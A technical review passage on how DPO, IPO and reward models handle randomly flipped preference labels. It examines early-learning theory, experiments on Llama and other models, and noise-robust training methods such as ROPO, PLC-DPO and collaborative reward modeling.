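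Memorization in the illustration is harmless, as it was for the language models that learned wrong sums. A new pair has none of the memorized private features, so its margin equals the shared lead, which stays positive. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* similarly argues that in real networks the gradients of correct examples reinforce each other, and those of mislabelled examples are too weak to interfere with them.

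When private features overlap, fitting every training pair lowers accuracy on new pairs. Suppose the private features point in random directions in a space with ten times as many dimensions as there are training pairs. Each new pair then slightly resembles many memorized ones, which adds noise to its margin. After IPO has fitted every pair at ε = 0.3, this noise would lower accuracy on new pairs from nearly 100% to about 90%. So even when the first steps strongly favour clean pairs, a developer can infer little from that about how much stopping early would help.

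### A theorem about finitely many steps

The most direct theoretical result for preference losses is a theorem by Im and Li (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026). *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) analyzed DPO by following the margin of each training pair over time, and the theorem extends this approach to noisy labels and other losses. It covers DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss max(0, 1 − z) has a constant slope until the margin z reaches 1.

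The setting is simpler than ordinary preference training. Every prompt has the same two possible responses, each a single token, such as Yes and No, and each response is correct for half the prompts. The network turns each prompt into an embedding, a vector of d numbers scaled to unit length. In the proof, training changes only the output layer, so the embeddings stay fixed. The embeddings of the two kinds of prompt cluster around two different directions. A parameter γ measures how tight the clusters are, and 2φ is the angle between their centres. All label flips are random.

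The proof first establishes the direction of the initial update. Training on one pair raises the margin of another pair with a similar embedding if their recorded labels match and lowers it if they differ, so the initial update points along the difference between the average embeddings of the two labelled groups. Random flips multiply the length of this difference by 1 − 2ε but, with enough data, barely change its direction. The proof then bounds how far the boundary between the two predictions can turn within a short training time. Finally, it uses the tightness of the clusters to show that nearly all new prompts fall on the correct side of the boundary.

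The result is a bound on the error rate for new prompts. With probability at least 1 − 4/N − 8/(N²d²), the error is at most

c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ))),

for some constant c, as long as ε stays below one half by a gap of order ((2 + γ)/γ)·√(log N / N). At d = 4,096, the width of the larger Llama models in their tests, the exponent is about −4 for γ = 0.1 and −82 for γ = 0.5. Im and Li also find that the data needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), apart from logarithmic factors. Raising the flip rate from 10% to 40% thus multiplies the requirement by at least 16.

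Another part of the theorem holds without clustering. Flipping every label in a dataset produces a model that makes the opposite predictions, so the average errors at flip rates ε and 1 − ε add to one. The error is therefore 50% at ε = 1/2, and it is nearly linear in ε around that point.

The formal conditions for the main bound are far stricter than the summary suggests. They require cos φ to be below 1/5, which means the two cluster centres must be more than 157° apart. They also require tan φ to be at most √(log N). Together, these conditions require more than 26 billion pairs. The second condition also excludes clusters that are exactly opposite, which is the easiest case, so it probably reflects the method of proof rather than a real limit on learning.

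The time limit matters more for early learning. Im and Li describe their regime as one where the loss stays within a constant factor of its initial value. The formal conditions keep the boundary's rotation so small that no margin can exceed about 0.01 under DPO or 0.0025 under IPO. In the illustration, the shared lead balances at 0.85 under DPO and 0.2 under IPO, so the theorem covers roughly the first 1% of the way there and stops applying long before memorization could begin.

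The theorem also concerns new prompts, not the order in which the model fits its training pairs. An informal argument extends it to flipped training pairs, since each differs from a new prompt only in its own small contribution to the update, of order 1/N. If that contribution is negligible, the model predicts the true label on most flipped pairs too. The theorem doesn't cover whether the model later memorizes these pairs or how that would affect its accuracy.

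Im and Li prove nearly the same bound for flips that are more common near ties. They also remark that if each pair has its own flip probability, the theorem should hold with the average probability, because the proof controls the number of flipped pairs. That is enough only if flips are unrelated to the embeddings. Even at a low overall rate, flips concentrated in one region would tilt the average direction as well as shorten it.

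### Tests on simulated data and Llama models

Im and Li first tested the predictions on simulated 512-dimensional embeddings. They trained a linear model for ten epochs with each of the three losses, raised the flip rate from 0 to 50% in steps of 2.5 percentage points, and averaged the results over 100 runs. With tight clusters, accuracy on new examples stayed high over a wide range of flip rates and then dropped towards 50%. The drop began at a lower flip rate when the clusters were looser, and at a higher one when the sample was larger. These runs used a few hundred to a few thousand examples, so the predicted pattern appears with far less data than the formal conditions require.

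They then fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B on two of Anthropic's evaluation datasets, each made up of statements that do or do not express a particular behaviour. The behaviours were a desire to remove safety precautions and a willingness to make acausal trades, which are deals between agents who cannot communicate. The average embeddings of positive and negative statements were 5.1 units apart for the first behaviour and 18.3 for the second. They trained for two epochs with β = 0.1 and averaged each result over ten runs.

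The better-separated behaviour kept its accuracy up to a higher flip rate under DPO, IPO and SLiC alike. For safety precautions, accuracy approached a straight-line decline much sooner. The starting model mattered as well:

| Model | Separation, safety precautions | Separation, acausal trades | Robustness to flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3 | 10.3 | lowest |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 18.3 | middle |
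| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.2 | 19.5 | highest |

Increasing the separation helped little beyond a certain point. The experiments support the claim that majority labels can outweigh random flips when the two classes are easy to tell apart. They do not test whether clean pairs are fitted before flipped ones, because Im and Li report accuracy on held-out statements, not agreement with the recorded labels on flipped training pairs. The experiments also cover only two behaviours, which differ in more than separation.

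### How well the assumptions fit real preference data

Im and Li checked their clustering assumption by measuring embeddings. The embeddings' lengths varied by less than 1% around an average of 139.6, and their cosine similarity with the centre of their own class averaged 0.96. This confirms that the embeddings are concentrated, but not that the classes are far apart. If the separations are on the same scale as the lengths, the two class centres in Llama-3.1-8B are only about 8° apart for acausal trades and 2° for safety precautions, while individual statements typically lie about 17° from their class centre. The model can still separate the classes because, in thousands of dimensions, most of that spread is irrelevant to the distinction.

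Ordinary preference data poses a harder problem. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) examines whether a language model's internal activations already separate chosen from rejected responses. The two clusters mostly overlapped, but their centres were distinct, even in models with no preference training. Shuffling the labels made the centres coincide, so the difference was not an artefact of the plotting method.

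Overlap is less damaging for pairs than for single examples, because what the two responses share cancels out. The relevant measure is how often a single direction ranks the better response higher across many prompts. Galatolo and Beloucif trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers on the activations, with 500 labelled pairs. The probes matched the recorded labels for 57% to 62% of pairs in HH-RLHF and more than 75% in Nectar, a dataset of ranked chatbot answers.

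Part of the gap on HH-RLHF comes from its wrong labels. If a quarter of all labels are random flips, agreement of 57% to 62% means that the probe ranks 64% to 74% of pairs correctly. So there is a shared direction, but it ranks roughly a third of pairs incorrectly. If preference training starts by learning something similar, agreement with the labels on flipped pairs would fall to around 30%, not zero. Many clean pairs would also start by moving away from their correct labels, so they would look like flipped pairs. More labels or a more flexible model might find better directions, so these figures are only a rough guide to the first steps.

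The single-token assumption fits Im and Li's experiments, which capped responses at six tokens, much better than it fits dialogue. With long responses, the gradient of a pair combines contributions from hundreds of tokens, many of them specific to that text, which plausibly strengthens the private features relative to the shared one. The proof also holds the embeddings fixed, whereas full fine-tuning changes them. The Llama results suggest that the broad pattern still holds when the embeddings change, at least on short answers.

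Real training also leaves the theorem's time window almost immediately. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, even the DPO run with 20% flips ended with a β-scaled margin of 6.4, over 600 times the window's limit. Any early-learning phase long enough to be useful must extend well beyond the part Im and Li's proof covers.

The illustration and the theorem also assume plain gradient descent, but preference training normally uses Adam or a close variant, which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. Adam's first step moves every weight by about the same amount, however small its gradient. In the illustration, flipped pairs would then move away from their labels only if a exceeded b, no matter how many pairs shared the feature. Real networks have no separate weight for each private feature, so this effect should be weaker there.

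Xu and colleagues argue that Adam only changes how fast a single margin moves. They acknowledge that this argument doesn't extend to the interactions between pairs, which give clean pairs their advantage. The best reassurance comes from Baygorrea and Gomes, who used Adam with a constant learning rate in their main experiments on digits. Their networks still went through a clear true-label phase.

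Finally, the strength of the shared feature depends on the model at the start of training. Galatolo and Beloucif found that earlier alignment moved the centres of chosen and rejected responses further apart on standard datasets, by up to 40%. But on PRISM, which records the preferences of people from many countries, the centres were distinct in the pretrained model and much closer, or indistinguishable, in the aligned one. A developer who adapts an aligned model to a group with different preferences may therefore start with a weak shared feature, which would give clean pairs less of an advantage in the first steps.

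## What has been measured in DPO and IPO training

An experiment in ROPO comes closest to a decisive test of early learning in DPO. Liang and colleagues flipped a random share of labels, trained with DPO, and compared the losses of the flipped and unflipped pairs. In image classification, a high loss partway through training is a usable sign of a wrong label. Liang and colleagues concluded that a high loss is not a usable sign under DPO, but their data support a weaker conclusion.

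### Losses on clean and flipped summaries

The pairs came from TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with summaries that people had compared. The team trained Llama-2-7B, computed the loss on every training pair after one epoch and again after two, and plotted clean and flipped pairs separately. The two distributions looked similar, and the gap between them narrowed in the second epoch. Of the fifth of pairs with the highest loss, about 34% were flipped, compared with 60% for a model trained with ROPO's own loss.

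Whether 34% is high or low depends on the flip rate, which the description of this run leaves out. The main experiments used 20% and 40%, and the two rates give opposite readings:

| If the flip rate was | Flipped share expected by chance | DPO: flipped pairs in the top fifth | DPO: clean pairs in the top fifth | ROPO: flipped pairs | ROPO: clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 34% of them | 16.5% of them | 60% | 10% |
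| 40% | 40% | 17% of them | 22% of them | 30% | 13% |

If 20% of the pairs were flipped, a flipped pair was about twice as likely as a clean one to end up in the highest-loss fifth. If 40% were flipped, it was slightly less likely than a clean one, which would mean that DPO fitted wrong labels better than right ones. The theory of the first training steps doesn't predict that, and no other DPO result suggests it, so 20% is the more plausible rate.

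Even then, 34% has two possible explanations. The model may have learned little. If margins follow a bell curve, a model that ranks 61% of pairs correctly and has memorized none of them would produce this figure. Or the model may have learned more and also memorized some of the flipped pairs. Without memorization, a model that ranks 70% of pairs correctly would put the flipped share at about 47%. The rates of agreement with the recorded labels on flipped and unflipped pairs would tell these cases apart, because they add up to more than 100% only if the model has memorized something, but Liang and colleagues report only losses.

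The narrowing gap is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the team changed the reference model between the two measurements. They measured the first epoch's losses against the fine-tuned starting model and the second epoch's against the model from the end of the first, so the second set of losses reflects only what changed during the second epoch. If a model had separated clean from flipped pairs perfectly in the first epoch and then stopped changing, every margin in the second measurement would be zero and the two distributions would coincide. The gap could therefore have narrowed because the model was memorizing flipped pairs or because training had slowed down.

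The comparison with ROPO is more informative. ROPO's loss adds a second term to the DPO loss, σ(−z), which levels off when the margin z is very negative. At the team's usual setting the total is about

0.25 · (−log σ(z)) + 3.5 · σ(−z).

When the better response leads by 2 on every pair, a flipped pair has about 1.5 times the gradient weight of a clean one under ROPO, compared with 7.4 times under DPO. But both losses fall steadily as z rises, so they rank the pairs in the same order for a given model and reference. The jump from 34% to 60% must therefore come from differences between the trained models rather than from ROPO's loss being a better detector. ROPO's full procedure also discards high-loss pairs partway through training, which may account for some of the difference, but the gradient weighting probably matters too. If so, how soon a model fits flipped pairs depends on the loss function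 as well as the data.

### A theorem about being close to the optimum

Liang and colleagues support their conclusion with a theorem. Take one clean pair and one flipped pair, and let P₁ and P₂ be the probabilities that a judge without label noise would prefer the better response in each. Suppose the model's predicted preference, σ(z), is within δ of the DPO optimum for the noisy data on both pairs. The clean pair is then guaranteed the lower loss only if

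δ < (1 − 2ε)/2 · (P₁ + P₂ − 1).

Their example has a flip rate of 30% and a true preference of 60% on both pairs. Random flips at that rate reduce a 60% preference to 54%, so at the optimum the model gives the recorded label a probability of 54% on the clean pair and 46% on the flipped one. These are 8 points apart, so an error of 4 points in each prediction can make them equal, and larger errors can reverse their order. Liang and colleagues consider a tolerance of 4 points very demanding for a model that has not converged. The tolerance is larger when preferences are clearer, reaching 18 points with true preferences of 95% and the same flip rate.

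However, DPO starts from a margin of zero, so it predicts 50% on both pairs, exactly 4 points from each optimum. A small step that raises the clean pair's margin and lowers the flipped pair's brings both predictions inside the tolerance, and the clean pair's loss stays lower all the way to the optimum. For any two equally clear preferences, the tolerance equals the distance from the starting point to the optimum.

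For ROPO's extra term, the tolerance also equals the distance from the start to the optimum. The optimum gives the better response a probability of 100%, and Liang and colleagues prove a tolerance of 50 points. The tolerances of 4 and 50 points differ because the two optima are at different distances from the start. The theorem does not show that either loss has an advantage before training reaches the optimum.

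The theorem describes a worst case, in which the model's errors on the two pairs are in opposite directions. Private features could cause such errors, and near ties tolerate only small ones, so the theorem identifies a real difficulty with ambiguous pairs. It doesn't establish how often the worst case occurs. Its optimum is also the minimum of the average loss over unlimited data, where the model can't memorize individual labels. A model trained for several epochs on a finite dataset can move well past that optimum.

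Liang and colleagues give no matching theorem for IPO, and high IPO loss would be a poor way to find flipped pairs anyway. The loss rises again once the margin exceeds 1/2, so a clean pair with a margin of 1.3 has the same loss, 0.64, as a flipped pair with a margin of −0.3, though the sign of the margin still distinguishes them.

### Win rates after each epoch

Liang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to compare each model's summaries of 500 posts with the chosen summaries in the dataset. These are some of the win rates for models saved at different epochs:

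| Model | Flips added | Epochs compared | DPO | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | none | 1 → 2 | 49.0% → 53.6% | 74.0% → 82.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 20% | 1 → 3 | 42.4% → 39.2% | 58.4% → 78.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 2 → 3 | 35.2% → 33.6% | 70.8% → 79.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 1 → 3 | 56.8% → 48.6% | 68.8% → 77.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 2 → 3 | 44.4% → 44.6% | 70.8% → 75.8% |

With added label flips, DPO models generally did worse after later epochs than after the first. Without them, Llama's win rate rose. We would expect this pattern if the models learned the true preferences first and then fitted the errors. However, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the only change under DPO that is clearly larger than sampling error is Mistral's fall of 8.2 points. The first measurement also comes after a whole epoch, so the win rate may already have peaked before then.

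Added flips had also lowered Llama's win rate by the end of the first epoch. It was 49.0% without them and 42.4% with 20%, so stopping after one epoch would not have recovered the loss. This fits the theory, in which a 20% flip rate leaves 60% of the push on the shared feature. A model can learn clean pairs first and still learn them more slowly because of the flipped ones.

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports similar early harm from flipped labels. It introduces Dr. DPO, a variant of DPO that weights each pair by how reliable it seems. Dr. DPO was ahead of plain DPO early in training, which the paper attributes to better handling of flipped pairs. Flipping 40% of the labels lowered plain DPO's win rate from 54.4% to 49.0%.

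### IPO with the same flips

For IPO, Liang and colleagues report only the win rates of finished models. The table shows how many percentage points each method lost when they flipped 40% of the labels. UltraFeedback and Alpaca Comparison are collections of chatbot answers that GPT-4 scored.

| Model | Dataset | DPO's loss | IPO's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 7.9 | 5.6 |
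| Mistral-7B | Alpaca Comparison | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Mistral-7B | TL;DR | 13.4 | 16.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | UltraFeedback | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Alpaca Comparison | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | TL;DR | 21.6 | 2.6 |

IPO lost less than DPO in three cases and more in the other three. On average it lost 7.3 points against DPO's 10.0, but only because of Llama on TL;DR. Without that case, IPO lost slightly more on average. So IPO's finite target gave no consistent protection against random flips, as the theory would suggest.

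*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* compares IPO directly with DPO on Llama-2-7B trained for one epoch, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. IPO did much worse. On TL;DR with 20% of labels flipped, it won 10% of comparisons and lost about 51%. With 40% flipped, it won 11% and lost 24%.

IPO's deficit shrank mostly because ties rose from about 39% to 64% of comparisons. IPO won no more often than before, so the smaller deficit does not show that it is robust to noise. More noise seems to have made the two models' summaries harder to tell apart, perhaps because neither model had moved far from its starting point.

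### Rankings that DPO rarely corrects

The pairs in HH-RLHF contain errors that nobody added on purpose. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2-7B on these pairs with DPO, three times each. They checked whether a model gave the chosen response a higher likelihood than the rejected one, which is a different test from whether its margin was positive.

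Researchers trained Pythia for five epochs and tracked 1,000 of its training pairs. At the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, the model had corrected its ranking of fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked against the label. Ranking accuracy did not improve substantially until much later, long after the validation loss had started rising.

Early learning, in which the model resists wrong labels until it overfits, can't be the main explanation for this result. If a quarter of the labels are wrong and the reference model gives the truly better response a higher likelihood 55% of the time, only about 29% of the misranked pairs have wrong labels. Even if every correction happened on a clean pair, DPO would still have left at least 86% of the clean misranked pairs uncorrected.

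Chen and colleagues have a better explanation, which is that the reference model's likelihoods are hard to overturn. Let c be the log of how many times more likely the reference model considers the rejected response than the chosen one. DPO reverses this ranking only when its loss on the pair falls to −log σ(βc) or below, which is the same as a margin of at least βc. They also prove a similar result for IPO. With β = 0.1, the requirements are:

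| c | Rejected response more likely by a factor of | Margin needed | DPO loss at that margin (starts at 0.69) | IPO loss at that margin (starts at 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 148 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 10 trillion | 3 | 0.05 | 6.25 |

A c of 10 is modest for long responses, since two 100-token answers reach it with an average difference of only 0.1 per token. At that value, DPO has to cut the loss by more than half before the ranking changes, and IPO has to overshoot its target margin so far that its loss returns to its starting value. An IPO model that exactly hits its target corrects only the pairs with c of 5 or less.

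Flipped labels make these corrections even harder. At a flip rate of 30%, where DPO's shared lead settles at 0.85, a pair with c = 10 would stay misranked even if training reached its optimum, unless the model memorized the label. For a flipped pair, leaving the ranking unchanged is the right outcome.

Likelihood ranking is therefore a slow and insensitive measure of when a model fits a pair. Chen and colleagues found that margins kept rising on the pairs whose rankings stayed wrong, so, judged by the sign of the margin, DPO was fitting many of these pairs throughout training. They could not separate the margins of clean pairs from those of flipped pairs, because the flipped pairs in HH-RLHF aren't labeled as such. The average margin over misranked pairs mostly reflects the clean ones, so it could rise even while the margins of the flipped pairs fell.

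A drop in win rate may not be evidence of memorization. Chen and colleagues followed Pythia through a single epoch of DPO and had GPT-4 judge 500 of its responses at various points. Win rate and ranking accuracy first rose together, but as the model's weights moved further from their starting values, win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. Memorized flipped labels are an unlikely cause, because the loss on held-out pairs was still falling at that point, and memorization that harmed the model's general preferences should have raised it. Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the margins too far damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining.

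DPO's later decline on the noisy summaries might have the same cause. Llama improved when no flipped labels were added, which is evidence against this, but that comparison covers one model and only two epochs. To attribute the decline to memorizing flipped labels, Liang and colleagues would have needed to show that accuracy fell on new pairs with correct labels.

### Methods that depend on early learning

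Several newer methods try to use the model's own margins to identify flipped pairs during DPO. They can work only if the margins separate clean from flipped pairs before the model has fitted both, so their results are indirect evidence about the order of learning.

The best of this evidence comes from *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*. It trains a small second network to give each pair a weight between 0 and 1. This network receives two numbers, the pair's margin and the sum of its two implicit rewards, and nothing tells it which labels are wrong. It learns by trying to make the language model's preferences stay the same when the prompt has been translated into Chinese and back. After one epoch, the average weights were:

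| Dataset | Flips added | Clean pairs | Flipped pairs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| TL;DR | 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| TL;DR | 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| HH-RLHF | 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| HH-RLHF | 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Flipped pairs had lower weights than clean pairs in all six cases. This difference must have come almost entirely from the margin, because reversing a random label leaves the sum of the two rewards unchanged. So clean and flipped pairs had clearly different margins within one epoch at flip rates of 20% and 30%.

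Errors already in HH-RLHF make the measured gap between correct and incorrect labels smaller than the real one. If a quarter of the original labels are wrong at random, the real gap is twice the measured one, or about 0.30 at the lowest flip rate. The same errors explain why the gap almost disappears at the highest rate. Flipping 40% of the labels in such a dataset leaves 45% of them wrong, so only a small majority are correct.

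This evidence has two limits. The weights show that the margins of flipped pairs were different, but not that they were negative, so the model may have been fitting the wrong labels slowly instead of predicting the true ones. The weighting also reduced the influence of flipped pairs during training, so the gap in margins might have been smaller under plain DPO.

The same paper tests a simpler rule that multiplies each pair's loss by σ(z), which gives more weight to pairs whose labels match the model's current ranking. It beat plain DPO on both datasets at all three flip rates, though by less at 40%. If we treat the weight as fixed at each step, the gradient with respect to z is proportional to σ(z)σ(−z), as it is for ROPO's extra term. This expression has the same value at z = +2 and z = −2, so it doesn't favour clean pairs over flipped ones when their margins are the same size. It only removes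 the extra weight that DPO gives to pairs whose labels contradict the model's ranking. The improvement over DPO shows that this extra weight does harm, but it doesn't prove that the model can distinguish flipped pairs from clean ones.

ROPO's ablations support the same conclusion. With 40% of labels flipped in UltraFeedback, ROPO's extra loss term alone raised Mistral's win rate from DPO's 82.7% to 86.3%. Also discarding the fifth of pairs with the highest loss added 1.7 points, which could be due to chance in a test of 805 prompts. Liang and colleagues call the filtering the most effective part of their method, but in this comparison the extra loss term contributed about twice as much. In the version published in 2025, they report that ROPO also beat its competitors under four kinds of more realistic noise.

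*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) goes further and lets the model reverse labels. The method compares each pair's margin with a running average and treats the pair as some mixture of clean, flipped and tied. The more a pair looks flipped, the more weight the method gives to the opposite label. Training begins with a period of plain DPO, because margins near the start are too small to be reliable. A correction method of this kind therefore has to wait until the margins are reliable but act before the model has memorized the errors.

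Because the method compares each pair's margin with a running average, it also needs only a weaker form of early learning, in which the margins of flipped pairs lag behind those of clean pairs but don't have to become negative. For example, if the average margin is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a pair with a margin of +0.4 is 1.2 standard deviations below average, and the method counts this as evidence of a flip.

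The method beat plain DPO in 60.5% of comparisons on average across several models, datasets and benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. Its win rate varied widely. On HH-RLHF prompts, it was 65% with Qwen2.5-7B but only 46% with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The main comparison used UltraFeedback without added flips, so it measures the quality of the final models, not how many labels the method corrected properly. Cho and colleagues ran separate tests with injected flips and report that the method could distinguish flipped pairs from near ties.

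*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach. It estimates how likely each label is to be wrong and weights the recorded and reversed labels accordingly. In Cho and colleagues' tests, it beat DPO on six of seven benchmarks with Qwen2.5-1.5B but lost on six of seven with Qwen2.5-7B.

All methods that rely on the model's own margins are vulnerable to systematic label flips. If the model picks up an annotator's bias towards longer answers early in training, a method that reverses labels could flip correct ones that favour a shorter answer.

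A training method can also set the order in which a model sees clean and noisy pairs. *Learning from Noisy Preferences* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies image generators, where one picture may look better but match the prompt less well. Its method, Semi-DPO, first trains on pairs that pass a consensus filter, then uses the resulting model to label the rest. Because the method puts clean pairs first, its success is only weak evidence about which pairs DPO would fit first in a mixed dataset.

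### How well the three claims hold up

No study appears to have published the most useful measurement, which is the average margin of known clean and known flipped pairs from the first steps of DPO onwards. Many training runs must have produced this data. For example, *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* describes an earlier method, MetaPO, that uses the history of each pair's margin to set its weight. For IPO, Xu and colleagues tracked the margin during training, but not separately for clean and flipped pairs. Im and Li plotted accuracy for both DPO and IPO, but on held-out statements.

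| Claim | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean first | Good indirect support at flip rates of 20% to 30%, weak at 40% | No measurement on training pairs |
| True label first | Plausible, but no published curve | No published curve |
| Peak and decline | Win rate falls in some noisy runs, with the cause unclear | Only the win rates of finished models |

When DPO is trained on randomly flipped preferences, the model probably fits the clean pairs first. The learned weights on two datasets support this, as do the losses on TL;DR if the flip rate was 20%. Clean and flipped pairs separate much less sharply than clean and mislabeled examples did in the image experiments, partly because preferences are harder to predict than the labels of digits or photographs.

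It is reasonable to infer from this that DPO has a true-label phase. If the model ranks more than half of all pairs correctly without memorizing any, its agreement with the wrong labels must be below 50%. But the first published measurements come after a full epoch, when the model has already trained on every flipped pair once, so they don't show how far that agreement fell or when it began to rise again.

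The evidence for a peak and decline is weaker. Mistral's win rate did fall on noisy summaries, but Chen and colleagues observed a fall on HH-RLHF while the held-out loss was still improving. A drop in win rate during DPO may be a good reason to stop training, but it doesn't show whether wrong labels contributed to the drop.

For IPO, all three claims remain open, and the DPO results are a poor substitute for measuring IPO directly. In theory IPO should also favour clean pairs at the start, but in the simple model with one shared feature, it fits flipped pairs much sooner than DPO does. If real training behaves at all similarly, IPO's early phase could be short enough to miss with one checkpoint per epoch.

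## What has been measured in reward-model training

The evidence on reward models has the same main gap as the evidence on DPO and IPO. Published experiments don't track known clean and known flipped pairs as separate groups from the first training steps onward. They do include a useful measurement on flipped training pairs at the end of training, and many results on the finished models' accuracy.

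### Loss and variance, pair by pair

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, trained a reward model on about 17,000 dialogues from HH-RLHF and recorded its loss on every pair in every epoch. For each pair they computed the average loss, the variance of the loss, and the share of epochs in which the model agreed with the label. They describe three groups:

- **Robust pairs** have a low average loss and low variance. Most pairs are of this kind.
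- **Non-robust pairs** have a high loss, and the model usually disagrees with the label.
- **Ambiguous pairs** have a high variance, and the model agrees with the label about half the time.

Many of the non-robust examples look like plain errors. In one, a first-time cat owner asks what they need. The chosen response is only "What do you want to know?", while the rejected one starts to explain how to look after the cat. One of the ambiguous examples pairs two reasonable answers about making pizza at home.

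These statistics contain no information about the order of events in training. Suppose the loss on one pair is 1.6, 1.0 and 0.2 in three successive epochs, and on another it is 0.2, 1.0 and 1.6. The model fits the first pair late and stops fitting the second, but both have the same average and variance. A flipped pair that the model ranks against its label for the first half of training and then memorizes would have a high variance and an accuracy of 50%, so it would be classed as ambiguous. The non-robust pairs are more informative, because a model that ranks a pair against its label in most epochs cannot have memorized that label early.

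To find out which pairs are useful, the team trained new reward models on different halves of the data. One half had the lowest losses, one had the highest losses, and one, which overlapped with the other two, had the highest variance. They used each reward model to train a language model and had GPT-4 judge the responses. The low-loss half produced a better language model than the full dataset did, while the other two halves did much worse.

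On HH-RLHF, the pairs that are hard for a reward model to fit do more harm than good. This is expected if the model fits clean pairs more easily than flipped ones, though some of the harm could come from pairs that are hard to fit but correctly labeled.

### Two models that choose each other's data

Zhang and colleagues built a training method on this result, called Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM). It trains two reward models side by side:

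1. At the start of each epoch, it sorts the pairs from the largest margin to the smallest, so that easy pairs come first.
2. In each batch, each model selects the pairs on which its own loss is lowest.
3. Each model then trains on the pairs that the other one selected.

Developers must decide in advance how many pairs to keep. The team kept 80% of pairs when it added no flips or flipped the labels of 20%, and 70% when it flipped 40%. At 40%, even a perfect filter would therefore have left about one flipped pair in every seven it kept.

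The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models prefer the better of two responses. The base model was Llama-3.2-3B.

| Training data | Standard, no flips | Standard, 20% | Standard, 40% | CRM, no flips | CRM, 20% | CRM, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% | 77.6% | 76.2% | 74.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.8% | 70.2% | unclear | 74.6% | 74.0% | 72.1% |
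| Skywork-Reward | 83.9% | 69.4% | 60.6% | 86.2% | 78.8% | 69.4% |

The unclear entry is 66.5% in the paper, but the overall score and all four category scores in that row are identical to those for HH-RLHF without flips, which is probably a copying error.

CRM did better throughout, and not simply because it uses two models. Combining the scores of two independently trained models gave only 68.8% on HH-RLHF, compared with 77.6% for the better of the two CRM models. With 40% of labels flipped, CRM also raised DPO's win rate on TL;DR summaries from 29% to 43%.

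It is less clear that CRM works by removing the added flips. On HH-RLHF, its lead is 11 points with no added flips and 10 points with 40% of the labels flipped. Errors already in that dataset could account for part of the lead, as could a general benefit from starting with easy pairs. Skywork-Reward, which its creators filtered for quality, provides better evidence that CRM works by removing flips. CRM's lead there grows from 2 points to 9 when 20% of the labels are flipped.

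### A model that filters its own data

The variant in which each model trained on the pairs it had selected itself did worst of the CRM versions tested, with 71.2%, 70.4% and 67.6% on RewardBench at the three flip rates. Zhang and colleagues argue that noisy preferences already shape a model's judgments early in training, so a model that filters by its own loss reinforces its mistakes.

That sounds like a direct objection to early learning, but the two are compatible. Suppose that 40% of labels are flipped and that, early in training, the model ranks 70% of pairs correctly. It keeps only the pairs whose labels it agrees with:

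- clean pairs that it ranks correctly: 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the data
- flipped pairs that it ranks wrongly: 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of the data

The filter reduces the share of wrong labels from 40% to 22%, but all the remaining wrong labels are on the 30% of pairs that the model already ranks wrongly. The filter has discarded every correct label for those pairs, so the labels left for training only confirm the model's errors on them.

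A second model with the same accuracy but unrelated errors would avoid this, and 78% of the labels it keeps on the first model's problem pairs would be correct. In practice, the two models share a base model and a dataset, so their errors overlap and the benefit is smaller. For example, if an annotator's bias towards long answers misleads both models, neither can correct the other's resulting errors.

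Early learning requires only that the model rank most pairs correctly before it memorizes, not nearly all of them. The difference hardly matters for image classifiers. At their best, the digit networks of Baygorrea and Gomes predicted the true label for nearly all mislabelled images, so self-filtering would have few errors to reinforce. Preferences are harder to predict, so a reward model's early predictions are a much less reliable guide to which labels are wrong.

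CRM made the problem worse by filtering from the first batch, when a new reward model's margins are close to arbitrary. PLC-DPO starts correcting labels only after a period of ordinary training.

Self-filtering still beat standard training, by 4.7 points without added flips and by 3.1 points with 40% added flips. Easy-first ordering may explain some of the gain, but if the early judgments had been mostly wrong, acting on them should have made the model worse. On balance, the ablation supports a weak form of early learning and is evidence against relying on early learning alone.

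### Flipped pairs at the end of training

Zhang and colleagues also checked how well a finished model's losses identify flipped pairs. They flipped 40% of the labels, trained a standard reward model, and took the 40% of training pairs with the highest loss. Of these, 78% were flipped, compared with 40% for a random choice and 83% for CRM. The high-loss group therefore contained 78% of all flipped pairs and 15% of the clean ones.

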